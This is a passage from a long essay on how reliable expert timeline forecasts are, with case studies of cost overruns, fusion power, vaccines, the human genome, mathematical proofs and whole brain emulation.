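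Some construction researchers reject Flyvbjerg's figures. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object to measuring overruns from the decision to build, before engineers have finished the design. If a city later adds two stations to a railway, their cost can count as an overrun even though passengers get a better line. Overruns measured from the signing of the construction contract are usually smaller. The 258 projects were also not a random sample, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues could use only projects with available records.

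The early estimate is still the right one for judging forecasts, because it is what people have when they decide whether to go ahead. Marshall and Meckling made the same argument about weapons. The people deciding which weapons to develop had treated the estimate as the price of the performance they wanted, even if an estimator whose figure proved too low could say that it was for a different design. But the critics are right that an overrun alone doesn't show that anyone managed the project badly or lied about the cost.

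### Why first estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved, which they called strategic misrepresentation. They argued that planners who made honest mistakes would have learned from them, yet overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Marshall and Meckling had described the same incentive. The contractor wanted the Air Force to accept its proposal, and the Air Force wanted Congress to fund it. Under contracts that paid whatever the work cost plus a fee, neither lost much if the estimate was too low.

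The lack of learning is weak evidence of deceit, however. Kahneman and Tversky's scientists and writers kept underestimating how long their own projects would take, even after repeatedly missing their schedules. The low estimates for the process plants are also hard to explain by deceit alone. The plants' owners were private companies spending mostly their own money, and Merrow and colleagues expected them to have much less room for deliberate underestimation than government contractors. Their early estimates were still only half the final cost. This weakens the case for deceit but doesn't rule it out, because managers inside a company compete for its capital.

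Marshall and Meckling believed that most of the error in weapon estimates came from changes to the design, and relatively little from mispricing the original one. A guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, and a programme that had planned fifteen test articles might need forty-five. Some changes came from new military demands. Others were necessary because the first design had failed, and these reflected unsolved problems even if they were called "changing requirements".

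Merrow and colleagues could separate the two more clearly. They corrected for deliberate changes in a plant's product or capacity, which affected only 9 of the 106 estimates. Unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and similar events together explained about a quarter of the average shortfall. Most of the rest was linked to new technology, complexity and poor project definition.

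Overruns can also arise when estimators are unbiased, because buyers prefer low estimates. Suppose five contractors estimate the cost of the same project, and their errors are independent and average zero. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 20% of the true cost, the lowest of the five estimates will on average be about 23% too low. A buyer who chooses it can expect to pay around 30% more than the estimate. If the project is novel and the typical error is 40%, the lowest estimate will on average be about 47% too low, and the expected overrun will be nearly 90%.

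Marshall and Meckling could see why estimates for novel projects would have large errors, but not why so many of the errors were in the same direction. Choosing the lowest estimate may help explain this, because it favours projects whose costs have been underestimated, and the effect grows with the uncertainty. Governments can introduce the same bias even with a single bidder, by approving projects that look cheap and rejecting those that look expensive.

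Incentives may also explain part of the gap between mature and immature programmes. GAO found that military laboratories seldom had the money to take a technology past TRL 5, so a technology's supporters often had to get it into a large weapon programme to continue developing it. Competition for funds also favoured weapons with unique features. Managers of the programmes with the least mature technologies may therefore have been under the most pressure to promise too much. The process plants are better evidence that novelty itself causes overruns, since that pressure was probably weaker there.

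### Cancelled programmes and who rates maturity

Averages often leave out programmes that go very badly. Merrow and colleagues studied only plants that companies had finished and started up, so their sample excluded processes that never worked well enough to justify a plant. The Army cancelled Comanche in 2004, before any of the helicopters entered service, so its 120% slip understates the delay, just as the open milestones do in the ten invented forecasts.

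Cancelling a programme can look like a saving in cost records. The Army ended the M-10 Booker, a light tank programme, after more than seven years, and its recorded cost fell by 62%. GAO left it out of its list of the year's largest cost decreases because the fall came from the cancellation. The Navy cut a class of frigates from twenty ships to two, and in late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. Average delivery times also omit programmes without a published date. The 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable system took an average of 11 years, and 17 others expected to average a little over 12. Another 15 had no reported date or a classified one.

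The maturity ratings may also be biased. In the 1999 study, the managers of each technology rated how mature it had been at the start after they had seen what happened next. The manager of a late programme might give a low rating because immature technology is a better excuse than poor management, which would exaggerate the link between TRLs and overruns. A manager still seeking approval has the opposite incentive, to call a technology ready when it isn't. That would make the link look weaker, because some troubled programmes would count as mature.

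### Discoveries made before the schedule began

Even the immature programmes in these records had usually passed the most uncertain stage. Marshall and Meckling excluded projects like the first jet engine and the transistor, and studied only weapons that used already tested ideas and components. None of the NASA programmes started below TRL 4, the level at which the parts work in a laboratory. The Army's munition was unusual in having a key technology at TRL 2.

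Mature programmes did well partly because their hard problems had been solved before anyone set a date. GAO recommends this approach because, as it wrote in 2006, "invention cannot be scheduled". Hughes waited more than ten years for its solar cells to mature before developing the satellite. The Navy used an existing weapon ejection system in its submarine when the new one it was developing didn't mature as expected.

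Ford was working on voice controls for cars in 1983, when the technology was between TRL 3 and 5. Ten years later, the company found that processors had become fast enough and memory cheap enough to make voice controls practical. Ford accepted the technology into the development of a new Jaguar in 1995, at TRL 8, and the car went on sale with it as a 1999 model. GAO recorded no schedule slip, because it measured from 1995. Anyone forecasting in 1983 when cars would have voice controls would also have had to predict the twelve years it took to get the technology into product development.

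## Histories of single milestones that waited on unsolved problems

Cost records usually begin after somebody has solved the hardest problems, as with Ford's voice controls. The history of a single milestone can begin earlier, with the first date an expert gave for it. Readers may then be able to tell whether the date was wrong because of the science, the money or the construction work.

### The 1976 plan for fusion power

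Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A reactor must heat this fuel to about 100 million degrees, which turns it into an electrically charged gas called a plasma, and confine it long enough to get back more energy than the heating took. The leading design since the late 1960s has been the tokamak, a Soviet invention that holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

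The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five possible programmes, because the agency didn't know how much money it would get. Four had a date for a demonstration power plant, but the fifth and slowest might never produce one.

| Programme | Demonstration plant running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
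| Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The accelerated programme was the cheapest because the government would have to pay the laboratories' running costs for fewer years.

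The planners listed 21 areas that still needed testing. Four were in physics, including how well larger and hotter plasmas would hold their heat. The other seventeen were mostly in engineering, including finding suitable materials and handling tritium. Even with aggressive funding, the date could move from 1998 to 1995 if early results were good, or to 2005 if they were disappointing. If a 1979 review rated the physics "poor", the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no date for that case.

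Congress kept a date but dropped most of these conditions. A 1980 law set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant, although GAO (1979) had warned that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially viable. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traced how the official dates moved. In 1974 officials expected a demonstration plant in the late 1990s. By 1984 the Department of Energy said practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off, so the expected date had slipped by at least 25 years in a decade. In 1990 the department adopted a target of 2025, which it dropped in the mid-1990s.

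Much of the delay came from a lack of money. The aggressive programme called for $686 million in 1985 and $835 million in 1987, but the administration requested only about $300 million and $200 million for those years (all in 1978 dollars). Dean, who had chaired the 1976 planning group, wrote in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the 1980 law was never carried out and that the government built none of the major test machines meant to follow the first. Managers also protected the tokamak by cutting other magnetic designs, which left fewer alternatives if the tokamak fell short.

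Dean thought that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built one of the cancelled machines. But he led an organisation that promotes fusion, and the record of a large machine that Congress did fund, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, gives some reason for doubt. It was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982. Congress expected it to reach breakeven, where the fusion reactions release as much power as the heating supplies, but its best result, in 1994, was about 11 million watts from nearly 40 million watts of heating. In the early 1980s physicists had found that plasmas lost heat faster as heating power increased, and they needed new ways of running the machines to make up for it.

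The 1998 date can't be scored because the money it depended on never came. The same is true of a later forecast. According to the American Institute of Physics, a presidential panel in 1995 still thought a demonstration plant by about 2025 was reasonable if the funds were available. The department's plan needed $366 million for 1996, but Congress provided $244 million.

### A funded machine and a missed deadline

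The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is a better test of how well experts can predict the physics, because its researchers had the money and a finished machine. NIF aims 192 laser beams at a small metal cylinder, which converts the light into X-rays. The X-rays crush a capsule of fusion fuel about two millimetres across. NIF's officials defined ignition as the fuel releasing more energy than the laser delivers.

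The laser opened in 2009, years behind its original construction schedule. That year, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, officials confidently said they would achieve ignition by September 30, 2012. Computer simulations suggested the fuel might release up to 100 times as much energy as the laser delivered.

Researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) missed the deadline for ignition even though the laser exceeded its design energy and power. They had improved their results a hundredfold during the two-year campaign, but were still a factor of ten short. An official quoted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) said the schedule had assumed that the simulations were a good guide, but they were not. Less of the laser's energy reached the fuel capsule than expected, and either some of the capsule's shell was mixing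 with the fuel or the shell was moving too slowly.

One of the panels that reviewed the campaign thought it was often unrealistic to demand a particular discovery by a set date and at a set cost, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012). The objection was fair, but it would have been more useful in 2009, when officials were promising a date.

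Four years later the official view had reversed. In its 2016 review, the government said it was an open question whether NIF could reach ignition at all, and set 2020 as the deadline for finding out. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion research at another government laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent the even compression needed for ignition. In Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016), Bodner said the review confirmed the prediction.

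NIF achieved ignition on December 5, 2022, as Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reported. The fuel released about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 1.5. Osolin (2024), in *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, credits a decade of improvements to the laser, targets, computer models and experimental design. Bodner had correctly identified a serious obstacle, but was wrong to treat it as decisive. Shortly before the successful shot, the team's models predicted only a slightly better than even chance of success.

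### ITER and the position in 2026

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, has been delayed for different reasons. It should produce 500 million watts of fusion power from 50 million watts of heating, but no electricity. When construction began in 2010, the target for first plasma, an early test of the machine, was 2018. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in 2016 ITER's council moved this target to 2025, and that a new plan in 2024 set 2035 for the first fusion experiments with deuterium alone.

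The two dates are for different milestones, so the gap between them is not a further ten-year delay. The 2024 plan replaced a brief early test with a longer first phase on a more complete machine. Full magnetic energy slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium slipped by four, from 2035 to 2039.

Most of the recent delay came from construction. Sections of the reactor vessel arrived with the wrong dimensions where workers had to weld them, cooling pipes had cracked, and the pandemic slowed factories. Fixing these problems didn't require a new theory of plasma, although the size and novelty of the parts made them harder to build. In the 1990s the main obstacle was money, since the partners completed designs but couldn't agree to pay for construction.

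Workers got faster once they had installed a few of the nine sections of ITER's vessel. They installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, and the seventh on November 25–26, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due by mid-2027. Workers already know how to do this job, so the time they take on each section helps to predict how long the next will take. It is of little use in predicting how the plasma will behave in the finished machine.

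Shankland wrote for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026) that only one machine in the world had achieved net fusion energy. That machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), and the claim counts only the laser energy that reached the target as input, while the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), no fusion experiment had yet produced more electricity than its facility used, although private investors had put a record $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of the year.

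Commonwealth's chief executive said that the company's demonstration tokamak, SPARC, was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Experts still disagreed about when fusion could supply commercial power. The 80% figure can help predict when SPARC will be finished, but several engineering problems from the 1976 list, such as making tritium inside a working plant, will still need to be solved at full scale.

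### The Human Genome Project

The US government formally began the Human Genome Project in October 1990 and planned to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. Biologists already had a reliable method, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977, and companies were selling machines that automated much of it.

But the method was far too slow and expensive. The largest genome sequenced so far belonged to a virus and had about 230,000 letters, and the project had to sequence roughly 13,000 times as many. Sequencing cost several dollars a letter, and an early goal was to bring this below 50 cents. Nobody knew which improvements would achieve that, but as with Moore's law, different kinds of improvement could each contribute, here in chemistry, machines and software, and researchers could measure their progress by the cost per letter.

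In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a rival company, later named Celera, and promised to finish sequencing the human genome in three years using faster machines. The public project then moved its target from 2005 to 2003. It announced completion in April 2003, after twelve and a half years instead of fifteen, and slightly under budget. Competition probably helped, but so did machines that neither side had when the public project set its original date.

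Whether the project finished early depends on what counts as a complete genome. The 2003 sequence, finished two years ahead of the target, covered about 92% of the genome and needed only cheaper sequencing. Most of the rest consisted of long repeated stretches, which researchers couldn't assemble from the short pieces their machines read. Those stretches needed a new method. In 2022 another group of scientists published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y, using machines that could read much longer pieces. If a complete genome means one without gaps, the 2005 target was at least 17 years too early.

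### Vaccines against HIV and COVID-19

On April 23, 1984, the US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus later named HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial of a candidate vaccine began in 1987, so her forecast was about a year too early. People often retell it as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986, which makes it look less accurate than it was.

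The larger mistake was assuming that a working HIV vaccine would soon follow. Large trials failed in 2003, 2007, 2020, 2021 and 2023. Researchers reported 31% fewer infections in a Thai trial in 2009, but the effect was too weak for general use. They knew how to make and test candidate vaccines, but not which immune response would protect people. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so they had no successful response to copy. The virus also mutates quickly and inserts its genes into human cells, where the immune system has trouble finding it.

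Expert forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine were too pessimistic. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020) reports a survey of 28 vaccine specialists that Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University ran in late June 2020. Most were Canadian and American academics, and the specialists averaged about 25 years' experience. On average, their best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada in September 2021. Their average for the soonest possible date was June 2021, and for the latest, July 2022.

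American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020 for people at high risk, and every adult in the United States was eligible by April 19, 2021. Eligibility for all adults came about five months before the specialists' average best guess, and earlier than their average "soonest" date. The specialists had also given the first large trial about a 40% chance of failing to show that its vaccine worked. In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech reported first results from such a trial, in which their vaccine was more than 90% effective.

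Officials who spoke of early 2021 came closer than the specialists, but that doesn't show they had better judgement, because they had political reasons to promise an early date, as Heckler may have had in 1984. The specialists knew that vaccines commonly took ten years or more and that the mumps vaccine, the fastest well-known case, had taken about four. By that standard, a forecast of fifteen months was already bold.

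The usual record was misleading because researchers had done much of the difficult work before the pandemic. Studies of related coronaviruses had identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as a good target and shown how to hold it in the right shape. Other researchers had spent decades learning to deliver genetic instructions to cells as messenger RNA. Most patients also recovered from COVID-19, so the immune system could evidently defeat the virus.

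Money sped up the rest, as governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages they would normally have carried out one after another. High infection rates also helped, because a trial can't measure protection until enough people have caught the disease. The same spending in 1984 might have produced more HIV vaccine trials, but researchers might still not have known which immune response they needed.

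### Open mathematical problems

Proofs depend little on factories, budgets or suppliers, so the difficulty in forecasting them is mostly predicting when somebody will have the right idea.

Hilbert's 1920 ranking, which put the proof about 2 to the power √2 last, failed because useful ideas came from sources nobody could foresee. In 1929 the Russian mathematician Alexander Gelfond found a method for a related number, and Rodion Kuzmin extended it to Hilbert's example the next year. Progress on Fermat's Last Theorem came from the theory of elliptic curves. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture in that field.

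This helps explain how Washington correctly forecast in 1989 that the theorem would be proved within ten years. By then mathematicians knew of a promising route to a proof, although nobody knew how to complete it. Hilbert had no comparable route for any of the three problems. A forecaster can reasonably move a date earlier when somebody connects an isolated problem to an active field, even though the connection doesn't guarantee a proof.

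William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times about P versus NP.

| Year of poll | Expect a resolution before 2100 | Think that P does not equal NP |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 62% | 61% |
| 2012 | 53% | 83% |
| 2019 | 66% | 88% |

Opinion about the answer became much more one-sided, while opinion about the date barely changed. Some of this may reflect who chose to reply, since the polls were not random samples. The 2002 figure is also lower because it counts people who had no opinion on the answer. But experts can plausibly become surer of what is true without learning when anyone will prove it. Few respondents will live to see their answers scored, because the date in question is so distant.

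Forecasts can also be based on records of old conjectures instead of opinion. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and updated the list in 2020. It estimated that half of such problems are solved within about 117 years. If the rate is constant, a problem has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, somewhat below Hisano and Sornette's 1%. Both collections come from Wikipedia, so they have the same bias towards long waits.

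No regular poll like Gasarch's covered the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians' recorded expectations were mostly remarks, such as Hilbert's hope of living to see a proof and Washington's guess that a younger colleague would. Metaculus published numerical forecasts, but the forecasters were not necessarily mathematicians, and even the last date they gave was about nine years too late.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released had 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written. AI therefore changed both the search for a proof and the amount of detail one person could write out.

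Checking the proof was also fast. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors on the first day. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several independent programs had accepted the whole proof by the next day. By contrast, referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. A forecast based on how long mathematicians used to take would have been too late for both steps.

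OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution had given some warning two months earlier. A few people had also expected AI to become useful by about this time. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. But he was predicting a general ability and gave no date for any particular theorem.

### Two forecasts that were too pessimistic

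In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wright had made the remark after a disappointing summer with a glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested model wings and replaced the figures they had been using. Their next glider flew well. Wright made his forecast when the brothers had the least reason for hope, just before they solved the problem. The remark was also private, and Wright recalled it seven years later, perhaps partly because it made a good story.

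Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a broader mistake. In September 1933, newspapers reported a lecture in which he called the idea of getting power from transforming atoms "moonshine". He was right about the method used at the time, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than it released because most of the particles missed.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the lecture and soon thought of another route. If a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, the reaction might sustain itself. Nobody then knew of an element that would do this, and chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium could be split until December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942, nine years after the lecture. Rutherford had given no date, and according to some reports of the lecture,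 he qualified his claim as based on existing knowledge. His error was to treat the failure of one route as strong evidence against all of them.

### What hand-picked cases can establish

The forecasts with a clear wait can be compared by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait. A result above 1 means the forecast date was too early.

| Milestone and year of forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Actual divided by predicted |
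|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | 50 years | 2.3 years | 0.05 |
| COVID-19 vaccine for the public, 2020 | 15 months | 10 months | 0.7 |
| Human genome, 1990 | 15 years | 12.5 years | 0.8 |
| HIV vaccine ready for testing, 1984 | 2 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 |
| Fusion demonstration plant, 1980 | 20 years | At least 46 years | At least 2.3 |
| Ignition at NIF, 2009 | About 3 years | About 13 years | About 4 |

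Averaging these figures would be pointless because adding another famous pessimist would lower the result and adding another fusion machine would raise it. The list is skewed toward famous cases, as are the mathematicians' forecasts that people retell.

A single case can still refute a general rule. NIF disproves the claim that money and a working machine guarantee a discovery on time, and the COVID-19 vaccine disproves the claim that specialists always promise too much. Cases can also show how an error arose, though not how common it is. NIF's managers, for example, built a schedule on simulations that nobody had tested under the right conditions.

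The causes of these delays are hard to establish because we can't observe the alternatives, such as how fusion would have progressed in the 1980s with the budget ERDA wanted. The causes may also be connected. Congress might have funded more machines if the early ones had performed better, so some of the delay that seems due to a lack of money may have started with problems in the physics.

Hindsight also affects which problems seem to have been unsolved. In June 2020, no regulator had ever approved a messenger RNA vaccine for people, and a careful forecaster could have counted that as an unsolved problem, even though it is easy to say now that researchers had solved the hard part of a COVID-19 vaccine before 2020. A fair test of whether unsolved problems make timelines less reliable would need people to classify the problems before they knew the outcomes, using milestones that weren't chosen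 because they make good stories.

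## Forecasts of whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation aims to reproduce the working of a brain, neuron by neuron, in a computer model. Nobody has achieved this for any animal, so people can still classify its unsolved problems before they know the outcome. Forecasts go back to at least 2008. In 2014, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University published one based on a simulation, with an explicit estimate for each part of the work.

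An emulation has to work the way the brain does, which is a stricter test than behaving like it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

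### The parts of an emulation

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The signals pass through junctions called synapses, and one neuron may have thousands. To map these connections, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The resulting map of neurons and connections is called a connectome.

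A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other. To find out, researchers record activity in living animals, using electrodes or microscopes that detect a glow from active neurons. They use the recordings to fit equations that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. A full model also needs rules for plasticity, the way synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear as an animal learns.

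| Part | Position by 2026 | Work remaining for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Whole fly brains, and about a cubic millimetre of mouse and of human brain | Known work on a huge scale |
| Tracing neurons | Complete maps of worms and flies | Mostly known work |
| Recording activity | Half of a worm's neurons, about 1% of a mouse's | Discovery |
| Rules for how neurons respond | Good equations, but few measured values to put in them | Partly discovery |
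| Rules for how neurons change | Models that fit particular laboratory experiments | Discovery |
| Computing power | A simplified network of human size, running slowly | Known work |

The known work is still daunting. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a millionth of the whole, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. But researchers can measure their progress by cost per neuron, as the Human Genome Project did by cost per letter of DNA.

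No experiment has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. Microscopes can't image deep into a mammal's brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose instead learning, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then applying this to dead mammal tissue. Nobody yet knows how to make that prediction, so the table lists recording as discovery.

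Plasticity is the hardest part of emulation to forecast. Synapses change over seconds, hours and weeks through different chemical processes, and drugs, sleep and stress all affect the result. The methods that can show every synapse work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't map a whole brain before and after it learns something. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless require even a minimal emulation to have full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections. The list of parts to emulate may also be incomplete, because they say nobody knows which other biological details matter, such as hormones or the brain's many non-neuronal cells.

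### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation arrives when the last of three things does. These are sufficient computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He included the software that traces neurons under neuroscience. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer chose:

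- how detailed the model has to be, centred on the electrical activity inside each neuron, with a variance of one level on a scale of increasing detail;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, where a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion;
- an S-shaped curve for computing power per dollar, fitted to a random sample of historical data, so that growth eventually levels off;
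- a date within the next 30 years when serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins;
- the time from then until scanning works, from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years (negative values become positive);
- the time from the same starting date until the neuroscience is ready, from a broader distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Among the runs that succeed, a quarter do so by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% succeed before 2040. Computing power is the last part to arrive in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

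Those dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never become good enough. If those runs are included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and the median moves to the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible. In the model, he also assumes that the neuroscience problem has a solution.

Sandberg's forecast dates depend heavily on the curve he uses for computing power, as his alternatives show. He used different historical data in earlier versions of the paper and tried steady exponential growth in an appendix.

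| Assumption about computing power | First quarter of successes by | Median | Three-quarters by | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, version 1.2 | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, earlier data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Not given |

Steady growth gives the latest dates because that curve follows the long historical average and misses the faster progress after 2000. Changing one assumption about computers, the part of the forecast with the best data, moved the median by 51 years. Sandberg writes that the alternatives don't drastically change his conclusions. That may be true of his general point that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but not of the date. With the earlier data, more than half the runs never succeed, so there is no year by which emulation is more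 likely than not.

Sandberg's model also leaves out memory, because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they were fast enough. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data are now the main hardware limits for mammal-sized models. Sandberg's model doesn't include energy use either, although in some of its runs one emulated brain needs more electricity than the whole world produced in 2010. Leaving out a requirement can only make the model's dates too early.

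He could compare scanning to the Human Genome Project, but he had no similar project for neuroscience. Forecasters would need to know how long similar problems took to solve, but they can't tell which problems are similar until they understand this one. The reference class, he wrote, "will become apparent too late to be useful." His 30-year standard deviation is therefore a guess, and he describes the model's results as largely a combination of his own guesses.

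A guess about which requirement will be met last can still be useful, because it shows how much warning people might get. If computing power comes last, researchers will already have emulated small animals, and people can track the falling cost of a human-sized model. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress.

Some of the model's inputs can also be updated. If every starting year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely, scanning would have been ready in about 2041 on average. Nobody had started an industrial effort to scan a whole human brain by 2026, and removing the years that have passed moves the average to about 2047. The model starts the neuroscience on the same date as the scanning, so the neuroscience also finishes later, and so does the whole project in many runs. Only the date for computing power stays the same.

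### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg's model grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In the report that followed, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation seemed to have a well-defined goal that people could reach by extrapolating current technology. They contrasted it with AI, where nobody had a clear measure of how far away success was. The contrast hasn't held up well, because emulation researchers still have no standard test of success and AI has advanced much faster.

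The roadmap's dates were for computing power. If Moore's law continued, computers would be able to run a human-sized network of simple spiking neurons by 2019 and a more detailed electrical model by 2033. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls this the closest anyone has come to a true model of a human brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of a real brain's speed, and each neuron had between a tenth and a fifth of the real number of synapses. The 2019 date was several years too early, even though it was only a forecast of computing power.

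Sandberg and Bostrom also stated their assumptions. They thought researchers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, provided they had a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If that is right, nobody has to explain intelligence or memory first. Finding the local rules is a smaller problem, but it is still unsolved, because nobody has found the rules for changes that last hours or weeks.

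### Forty years with a map of the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best available test of how much a map of neural connections helps with emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Tracing it cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Researchers have since mapped nine more worms.

In 2011 David Dalrymple was starting a project to record and model the worm's whole nervous system, and he expected to finish in two or three years. He would have been extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. It was still open in 2026, when the best models could reproduce basic movements but didn't learn. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons.

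Much of the difficulty is in measuring what the neurons do. The best recordings capture about half of them when the worm is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends its body into shapes that no tracking software can follow. Techniques that work in one species often fail in another, so Schons argues that the worm is in some ways harder than larger animals. That is a reasonable defence of the field, but it also means success in a fly or fish may not carry over easily to a mouse.

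The worm's brain is the simplest well-studied one, and researchers have not emulated it despite having a map of it and a fast enough computer for forty years. In this one case, the missing part was the neuroscience. In the main version of Sandberg's forecast, computing power is the part most likely to arrive last for a human brain, which needs vastly more of it. The worm's case suggests that his neuroscience estimate deserves at least as much attention.

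### Markram's ten years

The best-known forecast came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. On July 22, 2009, he told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said (*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, 2019).

In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded, for one of its largest research grants. Markram said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within ten years. He had also given a ten-year estimate in his TED talk four years earlier.

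The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that in 2014 Markram and two other leaders cut a large part of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project's board removed the three leaders from control the following year. The roughly 500 scientists who took part over the decade produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing as a guide to epilepsy operations.

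A shortage of money may be part of the explanation, since the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million. But it also changed its goals several times, and many neuroscientists had thought the original goal far-fetched from the start. The person who made the forecast wanted to lead the work, and most of the criticism came from others in the same field, so asking more neuroscientists would have revealed much more doubt.

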